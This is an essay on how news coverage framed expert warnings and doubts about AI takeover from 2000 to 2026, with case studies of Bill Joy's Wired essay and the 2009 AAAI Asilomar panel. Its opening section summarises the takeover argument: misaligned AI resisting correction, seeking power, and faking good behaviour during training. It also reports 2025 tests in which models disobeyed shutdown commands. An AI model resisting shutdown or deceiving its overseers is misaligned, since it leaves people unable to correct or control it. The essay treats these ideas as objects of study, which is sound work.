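# How news coverage framed expert views on machine takeover, 2000 to 2026

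## What counts as a takeover warning, and how news framing is studied

Machine takeover is a possible future in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting power over human affairs against human wishes, whether or not humanity dies out as a result. It is an example of what philosophers call an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The idea is nearly as old as the computer. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wrote in 1951 that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control, and in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Since 2000, journalists have repeatedly reported such warnings and have also quoted experts who think the fear is mistaken or premature. Few readers can judge that dispute for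 themselves, so what they believe depends a good deal on whom reporters quote and how they present the quotation.

### The argument and the doubts

The case for worry starts with companies building systems that pursue goals and trying to make them more capable than people. Nobody has a reliable way to give such a system exactly the goals its makers intend, and researchers call a system with other goals misaligned. A capable misaligned system would have reason to resist correction, because its makers could switch it off before it reached its goal. It would also have reason to seek money, computers and influence because they help with almost any goal, an idea philosophers call instrumental convergence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a clever misaligned system could fake good behaviour during training and seek power later. None of this requires a machine that feels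 anything, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the belief that AI must be conscious to be a threat as a common misconception.

Skeptics dispute different steps in this argument. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, argues that machines will not want to preserve themselves unless someone programs them to. The psychologist Steven Pinker attributes the human desire for dominance to natural selection and sees no reason why a machine should share it. Those who worry about takeover answer that a goal and some foresight are enough to give a machine reason to protect itself or seek dominance. They can also point to tests that the AI company Anthropic reported in June 2025, in which models under some conditions disobeyed direct commands in order to avoid shutdown or replacement.

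Some experts raise a subtler doubt, accepting that a system could have a misaligned goal but questioning whether it would seek power as a result. A system that wants to translate a book does better by translating it than by acquiring a data centre, and such specialised behaviour may usually work better than general strategies such as seeking power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) takes this objection seriously but finds it incomplete, because vast resources serve an open-ended goal, such as proving as many theorems as possible, better than moderate ones do. Other experts have thought the necessary machines too far off to matter, a doubt that weakens as systems improve. Still others complain that the argument cannot be tested. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which compares public statements claim by claim, traces the disagreement between one such sceptic and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent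 of the argument, to whether arguments for existential risk contain anything testable and whether they are self-contradictory.

From here on, "alarm" means an expert statement that takeover is a serious possibility, and "reassurance" means an expert statement that it is not, or is too distant to matter. A scientist who puts the chance of takeover at one in ten expects that it will not happen but still counts as alarmed, because one in ten is a high chance of losing control of the world. Many careful statements fall between alarm and reassurance and are hard to fit in a headline. For example, Rose Hadshar concluded in a 2023 evidence review, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, that the evidence gave little support to extreme confidence either that misaligned AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

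### What headlines merge with takeover

Newspapers often mention takeover in the same article, and sometimes the same sentence, as job loss, biased decisions, fraud and autonomous weapons. A useful way to tell them apart is to ask who ends up in control. When a firm replaces its clerks with software, the firm's owners are still in charge. A bank can withdraw a lending program that discriminates, and a criminal who clones a voice to rob a pensioner is using AI as a tool. Even a weapon that picks its own targets normally serves an army. These are all harms, and some are already common, but in none of them do people as a whole lose control to machines.

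The boundary is not always clear. In some takeover scenarios, people gradually hand over jobs and decisions until they can no longer take them back. A commander might also lose the ability to recall an autonomous weapon. An article about automation or autonomous weapons counts as takeover coverage only if it raises the possibility that people could not take back control.

Researchers who count articles face the same problem. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, sorted the drawbacks of AI that American newspapers mentioned, with separate categories for bias, fakes, and crime and war. Their category closest to takeover, "unforeseen risk, or run-away train", also covers any side effect that nobody foresaw, so its total can't be used as a count of takeover warnings.

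### Frames, false balance and agendas

A frame is the angle that a text gives to an issue. The communication scholar Entman (1993), in *Framing*, described framing as selection and salience, meaning that a writer picks out some parts of a situation and makes them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy, but need not do all four. In American news of the cold war, for example, reporters treated foreign civil wars as a problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as atheist aggressors and recommended support for the other side. Frames show in keywords, stock phrases, images and the choice of sources (the people or bodies whose words or findings an article reports), and equally in what a writer leaves out.

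Entman's main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600, and to choose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. The certain option was chosen by 72 per cent. When the experimenters described the same option as 400 certain deaths, 22 per cent chose it. Estimates of takeover can be reframed in the same way, since a one in ten chance of losing control is a nine in ten chance of keeping it. But making a choice in a laboratory differs from reading a newspaper, and Entman cautioned that a frame in a text may not influence its readers.

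Reporters who distrust frames often quote both sides instead. This can create false balance, in which two positions are presented as equally supported among experts when they are not. The standard study, *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), sampled 636 news stories on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 that dealt with the human contribution, 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were warming the planet and the view that natural variation alone explained the warming. This was misleading because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body on the subject, had long since reported a human influence.

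That verdict requires a standard to judge coverage against, and takeover has none. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the closest thing AI has to the climate panel's assessments. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the report notes that some experts consider loss of control implausible while others consider it sufficiently likely. Quoting one expert from each camp may therefore give readers a fair picture, while quoting only one camp may not.

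A critic writing in Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) granted that the climate study had found significant problems in science reporting, but objected that it conflated scientific findings with what governments should do. The distinction matters at least as much for AI. Two researchers can agree on the chance of takeover but disagree about whether to halt development, and a reporter who pairs them has set up a policy dispute, regardless of the headline.

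Agenda-setting is a different effect, in which coverage influences how important people think an issue is rather than what they think about it. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw first documented it in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential election. Readers judge an issue's importance by how much space editors give it and where they place it. McCombs reports that when researchers rank issues by coverage and by public concern, the two rankings usually correlate at +0.50 or better (+1 would be a perfect match). The evidence for an effect on politicians is much less consistent, and *Again the almighty mass media* (Walgrave, 2008) described it as "mixed and contradictory".

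### How content analysis works

Researchers use content analysis to learn whether a lurid headline about killer robots was typical of news coverage. They code many articles by fixed rules and count their features.

Researchers who study news framing first choose which outlets and dates to cover. Vicsek and her co-authors chose *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022, and kept the 208 articles that had AI as a central topic. This choice limits what they can conclude, because all three are elite American papers and the business-focused *Journal* supplied 100 of the 208 articles, so its coverage strongly affects any total.

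Lacy, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Issues and Best Practices in Content Analysis*, recommend testing search words for precision and recall. Precision is the share of retrieved articles that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant articles in the database that the search retrieves. The word "superintelligence" would have high precision for takeover but poor recall, since many articles that warn of takeover never use it, while "artificial intelligence" would have high recall but poor precision. A researcher who knows both figures can correct a count. If a search returns 55 articles with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.5, then 44 are relevant, and they are half of the relevant articles in the database, so the better estimate is 88.

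The researchers then write a codebook, a list of questions to ask of each article with rules for answering them. For the question "Does the article mention takeover?", the researchers must decide whether to count a joke about the *Terminator* films or a quotation that dismisses the idea. At least two people, and preferably three, should apply the codebook independently after practising on other material. Lacy and colleagues want at least one of them to be someone who did not write it.

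Last, the researchers check whether the coders agree. Raw percentages flatter them, because two people ticking boxes at random will sometimes match. The usual remedy is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advises relying on values above 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.8. These thresholds are harder to reach when a topic is rare. If two coders each find takeover in ten of 100 articles, but only seven of those articles are the same, they agree on 94 of the 100. They would agree on about 82 by chance, so alpha is only about 0.67, at the bottom of the range for tentative conclusions.

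Software codes the same article the same way every time, and it can process millions of articles. But it counts every article that matches the words people chose for it, including some that a human coder would have excluded as off-topic. Lacy and colleagues regard coding by software as a separate method with its own errors.

Frames are harder to code than topics because a coder looking for a "doom frame" tends to find one. Matthes and Kohring (2008), in *The Content Analysis of Media Frames*, therefore split the frame into Entman's four parts, had coders record features of each part separately, and used a statistical program to find which features occurred together. They applied this method to 1,000 *New York Times* articles about biotechnology and found three recurring patterns for 1992 to 1996 and six for 1997 to 2001. One of the new patterns, on genetically modified food, was the only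 negative frame in the decade.

### One story, coded twice

Here is an invented news item.

> *Machines could escape human control this century, scientist warns*
>
> There is a one in ten chance that artificial intelligence will escape human control this century, a leading expert told a parliamentary committee on Tuesday. She urged ministers to make companies test their most powerful systems for safety before release. An AI company executive told the committee that the danger was too remote to justify a law.

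A second reporter at the same hearing, with the same notes, might have written this:

> *AI company rejects call for safety-test law*
>
> An AI company executive told a parliamentary committee on Tuesday that the danger from AI is too remote to justify a law forcing companies to test their most powerful systems for safety before release. A computer scientist who asked for the tests said there is a nine in ten chance that AI will remain under human control this century.

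A coder who follows Matthes and Kohring might fill in the sheet as follows.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | AI may escape human control | Companies may face a needless law |
| Cause | Powerful systems go on release untested | Worry about a remote danger |
| Evaluation | AI is dangerous | The law is unjustified |
| Remedy | Compulsory tests | No new law |
| First source | Scientist, as "a leading expert" | Company executive |
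| Alarm and reassurance | One statement of each | One statement of each |

The bottom row shows that a coder who only counted statements for and against would record two identical, balanced articles. Entman warned against this kind of tally because it ignores which statements a reader will notice. The other entries depend partly on how strict the coding rules are. The first version only implies a cause, so a strict coder would leave that cell empty. The second never mentions machines escaping anything, so it would not be included in the takeover count under a codebook that requires an explicit mention.

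### Who counts as an expert

The label "a leading expert" carries more authority than "a computer scientist" but gives the reader less information. In coverage of takeover, journalists have applied it to AI researchers, philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, physicists such as Stephen Hawking, company executives and campaigners. These people have different kinds of knowledge. An engineer who trains AI models knows how they fail today, while a philosopher may be better at finding flaws in arguments about systems that do not exist yet. Nobody has observed a takeover, so none of them has the kind of track record that makes a surgeon or a bridge engineer an expert in the ordinary sense.

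Experts' interests also make it harder to classify them as sources. Executives have a commercial interest in AI, and safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI from causing severe harm, may depend on donors or employers who share their concern. Vicsek and her co-authors coded people with a current company post separately from independent experts, former employees and activists, but found that the independent researchers were often describing systems they were building themselves. Under a scheme like theirs, a scientist who resigns from an AI company moves to a different category with the same knowledge as before. The *International AI Safety Report* used a formal procedure to choose its advisory panel. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated a member, and over 100 experts contributed to the report.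 Reporters on deadline have no such procedure and often return to sources who have responded before.

### Four questions for each case

Asking who spoke, what they said and how journalists presented it makes episodes from different decades comparable. The first question covers the speaker's occupation and interests at the time, as well as the people reporters could have called but didn't. The second can be answered only from the original essay, letter or interview, because editors who need space cut qualifications such as "if" and "within a century" first. The evidence for the third is the headline, the picture, the order of the sources, the label attached to each, and anything else the article merged with takeover.

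The hardest question to answer is what followed a news story, including replies from other experts, later coverage, and policy uptake, meaning the appearance of the concern in official reports, institutions, bills or laws. A law passed after a story may have had other causes. The minister may have read the scientists' letter rather than the article, or a new product may have alarmed both the minister and the reporter in the same week. Walgrave and Van Aelst argue in *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* that the influence of news on politicians depends on conditions, so each case needs its own evidence, such as an official citing the coverage or a draft that changed after the coverage appeared.

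## Bill Joy's essay in Wired, 2000

In March 2000, *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us*, a long essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist and a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) could lead to human extinction, and that scientists should give up some of the research. Other writers had already made most of his points, but national newspapers covered Joy's version within days, and their stories about it were very different.

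### The argument

Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and received part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book, which predicted that people would become nearly immortal by merging with robots. In one passage, machines come to make better decisions than people, so people leave more decisions to them, until the systems that keep society running are too complex for people to manage. People then depend on the machines too much to switch them off. Kurzweil revealed only on the next page that he was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but could not dismiss the passage.

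Joy found a harsher prediction in a book by Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec compared people to the marsupials of South America, which mostly died out after a land bridge let in competitors from the north. In a free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live, although governments could delay this by taxing the robots' output. Machines take over by being useful in Kaczynski's scenario and by outbidding people in Moravec's. Neither scenario involves the misaligned goals that worry safety researchers today.

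Joy himself connected these scenarios to genetics and nanotechnology through self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an organism or machine that copies itself can spread beyond control. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large facilities, but Joy expected that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the new technologies. He therefore thought a small group or even one person could cause a catastrophe. He feared that genetics could produce an engineered plague and that nanotechnology could produce "gray goo", a mass of microscopic replicators that escape from a laboratory and destroy the living world.

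Only about a quarter of the essay, mostly near the beginning, concerns intelligent machines, and that part is the least well argued. Joy expected that by 2030 there would be computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He thought they would make an intelligent robot possible, and he called it a small step from there to a "robot species" that could copy itself. He did not explain why faster hardware would produce intelligence, and he admitted that in decades of designing software and microprocessors he had never felt he was designing an intelligent machine.

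Joy proposed that people stop developing the most dangerous technologies and stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge, which he called relinquishment. He rejected defensive shields because an artificial immune system against gray goo might itself attack the living world. He modelled his proposal on the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which international treaties later reinforced. Inspectors would have to check companies as well as government laboratories, and scientists would adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath. The precedent is weaker than Joy suggested, since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty on biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Joy conceded that the three technologies he warned about would be harder to police than weapons because companies wanted to sell them.

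### An insider's warning

Newspapers treated Joy's career as a large part of the story. Joel Garreau of *The Washington Post*, in a report reprinted in Atlee's *Are we awake yet?* (2000), found the prediction striking because it came from "a man who invented much of" the technology rather than from one of its critics. Markoff (2000) observed in *The New York Times* that such warnings had typically come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream. *The Globe and Mail*'s *Technology close to being out of control, respected Silicon Valley figure writes* (2000) called the warning "all the more disturbing" because of Joy's credentials.

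Joy had developed an early version of the Unix operating system, helped to create the Java programming language and co-chaired a presidential commission on information technology. But he had not worked on AI, genetics or nanotechnology, and he wrote in the essay that he came to the subject as a generalist. None of the three reports mentioned this. Reporters again gave prominence to insiders' warnings from Geoffrey Hinton in 2023 and Jacob Coxon in 2026, both of whom had worked on AI.

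The reports differed on what the danger was. *The Globe and Mail* opened with a nightmare world in which "supersmart machines force mankind into extinction", making the main point of a subject that took up a quarter of the essay. Garreau's story in the *Post* ran under the headline "From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction" and put the danger within two generations, a time frame that is not in the essay and may come from his interview with Joy. Most of the story concerned artificial plagues and the "one crazy person" who might release them. Markoff also led with the danger from small groups and individuals, and gave superintelligent machines one paragraph. A researcher counting takeover stories would readily include the *Globe*'s but hesitate over the *Post*'s, because it mentioned robots more intelligent than people but not a loss of control to them.

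News coverage also left out some of Joy's caveats and proposals. Joy had written that he saw some merit in Kaczynski's reasoning "in this single passage". Markoff ended the quotation just before those words, and Garreau reported that Joy found himself "essentially agreeing" with a core argument of the Unabomber. Markoff did explain Joy's proposal, relinquishment, and the biological weapons precedent for it. Garreau left both out and ended with Joy struggling to say how he would stop the danger, so Joy appeared to *Post* readers to have no proposal.

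None of the three newspapers quoted an AI researcher on whether machines could take over. Garreau quoted only one outsider, the internet pioneer Stewart Brand, who vouched for Joy's temperament. The *Globe* relied on software executives at an industry conference in Arizona. Markoff came closest by quoting Danny Hillis, a computer scientist who had founded a supercomputer company, but Hillis commented on how unusual Joy was and said nothing about robots. Markoff also quoted Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's technology chief, then on leave, who said that people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology because change frightens them. This explanation of why people worry would apply equally well to a justified warning.

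Three weeks later, *Wired News* did quote researchers, in a report headlined "Valley to Bill Joy: 'Zzzzzzz'" (Chaudhry, 2000). Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology expert, thought relinquishment foolish because other countries would go ahead anyway. John Koza, a professor who worked on programs that evolve, said scientists had discussed all these issues in the early 1990s. Moravec told Chaudhry that people would turn into robots, which was "both inevitable and desirable". The leading robotics researcher in the coverage thus accepted the forecast and objected only to Joy's wish to prevent it, which makes his view hard to place in a simple count of alarm and reassurance.

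The essay stayed in the news for months. In July, Karin (2000), the head of an American supercomputing partnership, mentioned a CNN interview with Joy and "a lot of buzz". Some of the coverage was disrespectful. Postrel's *Joy, to the World* dismissed the essay as a "techno-celebrity's childish manifesto".

Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000) took an ironic tone toward everyone at an October conference at Carnegie Mellon, where Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec all gave their forecasts. It noted that another speaker, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, had predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985. The magazine suggested that a student could still earn a doctorate for a robot that loaded a dishwasher without breaking the crystal. Raj Reddy, who had founded the university's robotics institute, told the audience that none of the three men's predictions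 would come true, because society would not invest billions of dollars in robots that exceed human capabilities. His forecast about investment was wrong, as companies have since spent far more than that trying to build AI that outperforms people.

### The replies

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought Joy had left society out of his argument. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) recalled that forecasters in the 1950s had expected a nuclear power plant in every home. Protesters, regulators, treaties and the worried neighbours of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl nearly halted the industry's growth. Genetically modified crops had looked just as unstoppable until consumers began to boycott them. Brown and Duguid argued that forecasters miss such forces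 because they follow one technology in isolation and count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as though every step after the first were easy.

In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) added that replicators depend on their surroundings, so people can contain them by changing those surroundings, as sanitation did with disease. This is a good reply to gray goo, but a capable machine, unlike a germ, could anticipate attempts to contain it. Brown and Duguid dismissed intelligent robots on the grounds that robots could not learn in any significant way and that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching a five-year-old's language and common sense. That was a fair description in 2000, but language models now learn from text and converse fluently, so this part of the reply no longer holds.

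Brown and Duguid also cited a poll taken at Humanoids 2000, a robotics conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Experts there rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five. Brown and Duguid did not report how many people answered. Rodney Brooks, the director of MIT's AI laboratory, was more cautious in his opening talk. He told the conference that its ideas about how people would use robots in 20 years were probably "completely wrong", according to MIT News' *Experts on humanoid robots discuss their creations' future* (2000).

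The historical examples support Brown and Duguid's case less than they wanted. Nuclear power slowed partly because of accidents that the world survived and could learn from, whereas a takeover might not allow a second attempt. Joy's own comparison was with nuclear weapons, where scientists' warnings failed to prevent an arms race. Brown and Duguid also argued that alarming prophecies can defeat themselves by prompting people to act. On that view, Joy's essay was part of the social correction they said he had overlooked, and they accepted this and thanked him for it. They objected mainly to his gloom and to his reliance on scientists refusing to do dangerous work, and wanted new institutions instead. They also warned that exaggerated threats can do harm, as when the economist Thomas Malthus's forecast of famine helped to justify harsh treatment of the poor. Joy had acknowledged that enforcing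 relinquishment would mean losing some privacy and freedom.

Kurzweil shared Joy's forecast but rejected his remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In The Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003), he added that broad relinquishment would only distract people from developing defences. His case on enforcement was strong, since Joy told Markoff that he doubted anyone could rein in commercial development. His confidence in defence is harder to justify. Joy thought destructive uses of nanotechnology were much easier to create than constructive ones, and defending against machines more intelligent than people would probably require other such machines, which people would also have to control.

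In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2001), Kurzweil said he was often paired with Joy as the optimist against the pessimist, although he shared Joy's concerns about self-replication. The pairing left out people who doubted the forecast itself, such as Michael Dertouzos, the head of MIT's computer science laboratory, who wrote that faster chips would not necessarily be smarter. In MIT Technology Review's *Intelligent Machines* (2000), he also rejected relinquishment because people can seldom tell where technology is heading, a argument that, if correct, would weaken confident reassurance as well.

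### Congress takes up nanotechnology

The clearest official sequel to the essay was a congressional hearing on nanotechnology three years later. The US House of Representatives' science committee held it in April 2003 to examine the technology's social implications while considering a bill to fund the research. Kurzweil was among the witnesses (House Science Committee, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, 2003) and told the committee that people had a moral imperative to continue (Kurzweil, *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, 2003). Another witness, the political scientist Langdon Winner, recommended citizens' panels to examine the technology, according to the newsletter NetFuture. Semiconductor Digest reported that he also wondered whether much of the money would be "badly wasted". The committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, emphasised environmental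 and health risks in his opening statement, according to the House Science Committee's *Hearing on H.R. 766* (2003).

When the committee met again to amend the bill, its members argued about gray goo. Two of them, Brad Sherman and Chris Bell, asked for 5 per cent of the research money to go to social and ethical questions, the same share as in the Human Genome Project. Joy was one of several likely influences. Lifeboat Foundation's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) traced the members' concern to science fiction such as Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, in which swarms of tiny robots hunt living creatures. The engineer Eric Drexler had described runaway replicators in 1986.

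President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act in December 2003. It required the federal research programme to consider ethical and social concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology to develop AI that exceeds human capacity, and it named citizens' panels as one way to consult the public. The act provided for the study of some of the dangers Joy described, but it also funded more of the research he wanted to limit.

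### Robots in the news, 2001 to 2008

Very few people worked on AI risk in these years. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Magazine writers were often more interested in whether robots worked than in AI risk. *The Age of Robots*, a *U.S. News & World Report* cover story from April 2001, reported that most researchers expected to solve the remaining problems with robot bodies. It then discussed robot brains and described Kismet, an MIT robot head that needed 15 external computers.

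Writers who did raise the danger sometimes cited Joy and alluded to films. In October 2000, Dixon (2000) presented Joy's warning in *Manifest Technology* under the heading "Star Trek or Terminator?" eWeek's *March of the A.I. Robots* compared intelligent robots to Frankenstein's monster and cited Joy, whom it wrongly called Sun's chief executive, for the fear that such robots might replicate and contribute to humanity's demise. These articles are too few to show how often reporters contacted Yudkowsky or Bostrom, but they show that Joy could serve as the spokesman for fear of AI even though he was a software designer who had written mostly about other technologies.

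## The scientists' meeting at Asilomar, 2009

The first newspaper reports on Joy's essay quoted no AI researcher on whether machines could take over. In 2008 the field's scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), put that question to a panel of 25 researchers. The panel was sceptical overall, but headlines in the summer of 2009 described scientists who feared that machines would outsmart people.

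### The panel and its task

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of AAAI, set up the panel and chaired it with Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist. The members were prominent AI researchers, including Sebastian Thrun, who built self-driving cars, and Andrew Ng, a specialist in machine learning. After several months of discussion by email and telephone, 19 of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

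AAAI asked the panel to review and respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". It cited Good's intelligence explosion and the writings of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who predicted a "singularity" in which machines would surpass human intelligence and transform the world. The panel's other tasks included considering research guidelines and policies to constrain autonomous systems. AAAI wanted a report on the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties, wording that left open whether they were justified.

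Molecular biologists had met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA, then a new technique for combining genetic material from different organisms. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, said they chose Asilomar mainly because it was "a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", but also for the symbolism. They then played down the comparison, noting that the biologists had met during a moratorium on their research, whereas AI had advanced gradually and its own scientists found the pace somewhat disappointing.

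Wallach and Allen (2009) pointed out in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that nobody from the small field of machine ethics took part. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Joy were not members either. The panel probably knew better than any of them what AI systems could do in 2009, but it assessed the case for worry without the people making that case.

### What the panel concluded

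The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman, published an interim report in August 2009. One of the panel's three groups had examined the long-term fears, and the chairs reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. They attributed the fears to the general public, science-fiction writers and futurists, who in the group's view focused on radical outcomes and overlooked more ordinary opportunities and problems.

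The members' reassurance came with reservations. They agreed that more research on predicting and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that technical work could show how likely one was and what risks the different versions carried.

The group then recommended telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and why scientists felt comfortable. The interim report did not give those reasons. It mentioned that AI had progressed slowly, which is a reason to expect a takeover later but not to think it impossible. When a book reprinted the report in 2012, as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), the abstract still described the final report as not yet issued.

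The word "overall" also covered some disagreement. David McAllester, who led the group on long-term fears, told the blog Computational Complexity (*The Singularity*, 2009) that machines might surpass human thought within a couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, which language models have since made possible, and that a computer would later improve itself repeatedly in an "AI chain reaction". This was a forecast rather than a warning, but most of his colleagues apparently doubted it, and the chairs did not mention his dissent.

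The other two groups discussed nearer-term problems. One covered privacy, smoother handovers between automated systems and people, and the possibility that criminals or hostile governments would use AI. The other considered who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm, and what might follow when robots appear to have feelings.

### The front page of *The New York Times*

On 15 July, before the interim report came out, Horvitz, Selman and six other members presented highlights of the study at a large AI conference in Pasadena, in a session titled *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (IJCAI, 2009). Ten days later *The New York Times* published "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man" (AAAI, *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*). John Markoff, who had covered Joy's essay in 2000, wrote the front-page story.

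The headline attributed to the scientists a fear that most of them had doubted. Near the top of the story, Markoff described computer scientists "impressed and alarmed by advances in artificial intelligence" who were debating whether to limit research that might lead to "loss of human control over computer-based systems". *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) later quoted this sentence. The phrase about loss of control is close to AAAI's instructions to the panel, but "impressed and alarmed" is harder to reconcile with the interim report, in which the chairs described "a deep enthusiasm and optimism" among the members. Because Markoff first cited the scientists as a group, readers could not tell from his sentence which members were alarmed, or about what.

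Markoff reported the scepticism, but after the alarm. According to Fondazione Bassetti's *Will Machines Outsmart Humans* (2009), a summary by an Italian foundation concerned with responsible innovation, he wrote that all the scientists thought the technology was a long way from HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The story then moved on to robots taking people's jobs and military machines falling into the hands of criminals and terrorists. A few weeks later, the chairs made the stronger claim that the radical outcomes were unlikely. A reader could accept that HAL was a long way off and still expect a takeover one day.

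Some people in computing found the story absurd. The blog Computational Complexity compared it to "a bad science fiction story" but described the panel's members as reasonable. Its author went further than the panel and predicted that a singularity would never happen, because people think in ways that computers cannot.

### Killer robots

Times Online in London followed in early August with *Scientists Fear a Revolt by Killer Robots* (Arlidge, 2009). Arlidge wrote that researchers were so worried about being outsmarted that they had held a "secret meeting" to discuss limiting their work. The meeting had been private, but he also mentioned that the scientists had since presented their findings at the Pasadena conference. He wrote that they feared scenarios from the *Terminator* films and *The Matrix* could come true. He did not report until the fourteenth of 19 paragraphs that they dismissed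 fears about the singularity as fanciful.

Arlidge's first named source was Horvitz, who said the technologies could be used in "good ways or scary ways". The next two, Alan Winfield and Noel Sharkey, were British professors who had not been on the panel. Winfield wanted new robots to undergo trials like those for drugs. Sharkey warned about armed robots. Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009) reported that month that he thought robots lacked the discrimination needed to choose whom to kill. This was almost the opposite of the concern in Arlidge's headline, but the story placed his warning among fears of machines that understand too much.

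Arlidge also reported that criminals were already using AI viruses to steal people's identities. Horvitz and Selman gave a conflicting account of the facts in the same month. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet put AI to such malevolent uses, although they considered this easy to imagine.

One detail became more alarming with each retelling. Late in his story, Arlidge explained that a speaker had used the phrase "the cockroach stage" to describe how hard some computer viruses were to eradicate. But in his third paragraph, he had applied the comparison to computer systems in general, including those used for waging war. The news agency Press Trust of India (PTI) then retold the story in *Revolt by killer robots worries scientists* and left out the cockroach comparison. It reported that the systems doing a growing share of society's work had "already reached a level of indestructibility".

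PTI's report opened by saying that scientists had "painted a nightmare scenario of a revolt by killer robots". The version on the defence news site Brahmand carried a still from a *Terminator* film. The panel's dismissal of the singularity came in the last sentence, which an editor short of space would usually cut first.

Other outlets reported the scepticism but presented it oddly. Newser used the headline *Experts Fear Robots Will Outsmart Humans*, but reported in the first paragraph that the researchers had concluded that runaway superintelligence seemed unlikely. Gizmodo, a technology site, treated the meeting as a source of "cautionary" tales and set against it the investor Chris Dixon, who said that the AI researchers he knew were "embarrassed by the lack of progress". The chairs' report contained much the same observation, so Gizmodo was presenting a point that the scientists made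 themselves as a rebuttal to them. A coder counting alarm and reassurance in that article might record the panel as alarmed.

Fondazione Bassetti repeated the scientists' view that HAL was far away, but still concluded that the world seemed to be moving closer to "Terminator territory". It had just discussed two articles from *The Guardian* that dealt partly with military robots. One of those articles dated from 2006 and concerned machines under direct human control.

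### Where the alarm came from

AAAI itself had asked the panel about loss of control, in nearly the words that Markoff used, so journalists did not invent the subject. AAAI had also told the panel to consider guidelines for research, and the chairs had chosen a venue associated with scientists restraining their own work. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman described the meeting as "modeled after" the 1975 meeting. A reporter who knew only the panel's instructions and venue could fairly have written that AI scientists were taking the possibility of losing control seriously enough to study it.

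AAAI convened the panel because other people were worried, but the *Times* headline wrongly attributed that worry to the panel itself. This mistake was easier to make because the chairs' written statement of scepticism did not appear until after the front-page story. Markoff could also draw on what members told him, and some of them may have expressed more alarm than the chairs did when summarising the whole group's views. He reported job losses as one of the scientists' concerns. The interim report does not mention them, but someone may still have raised them.

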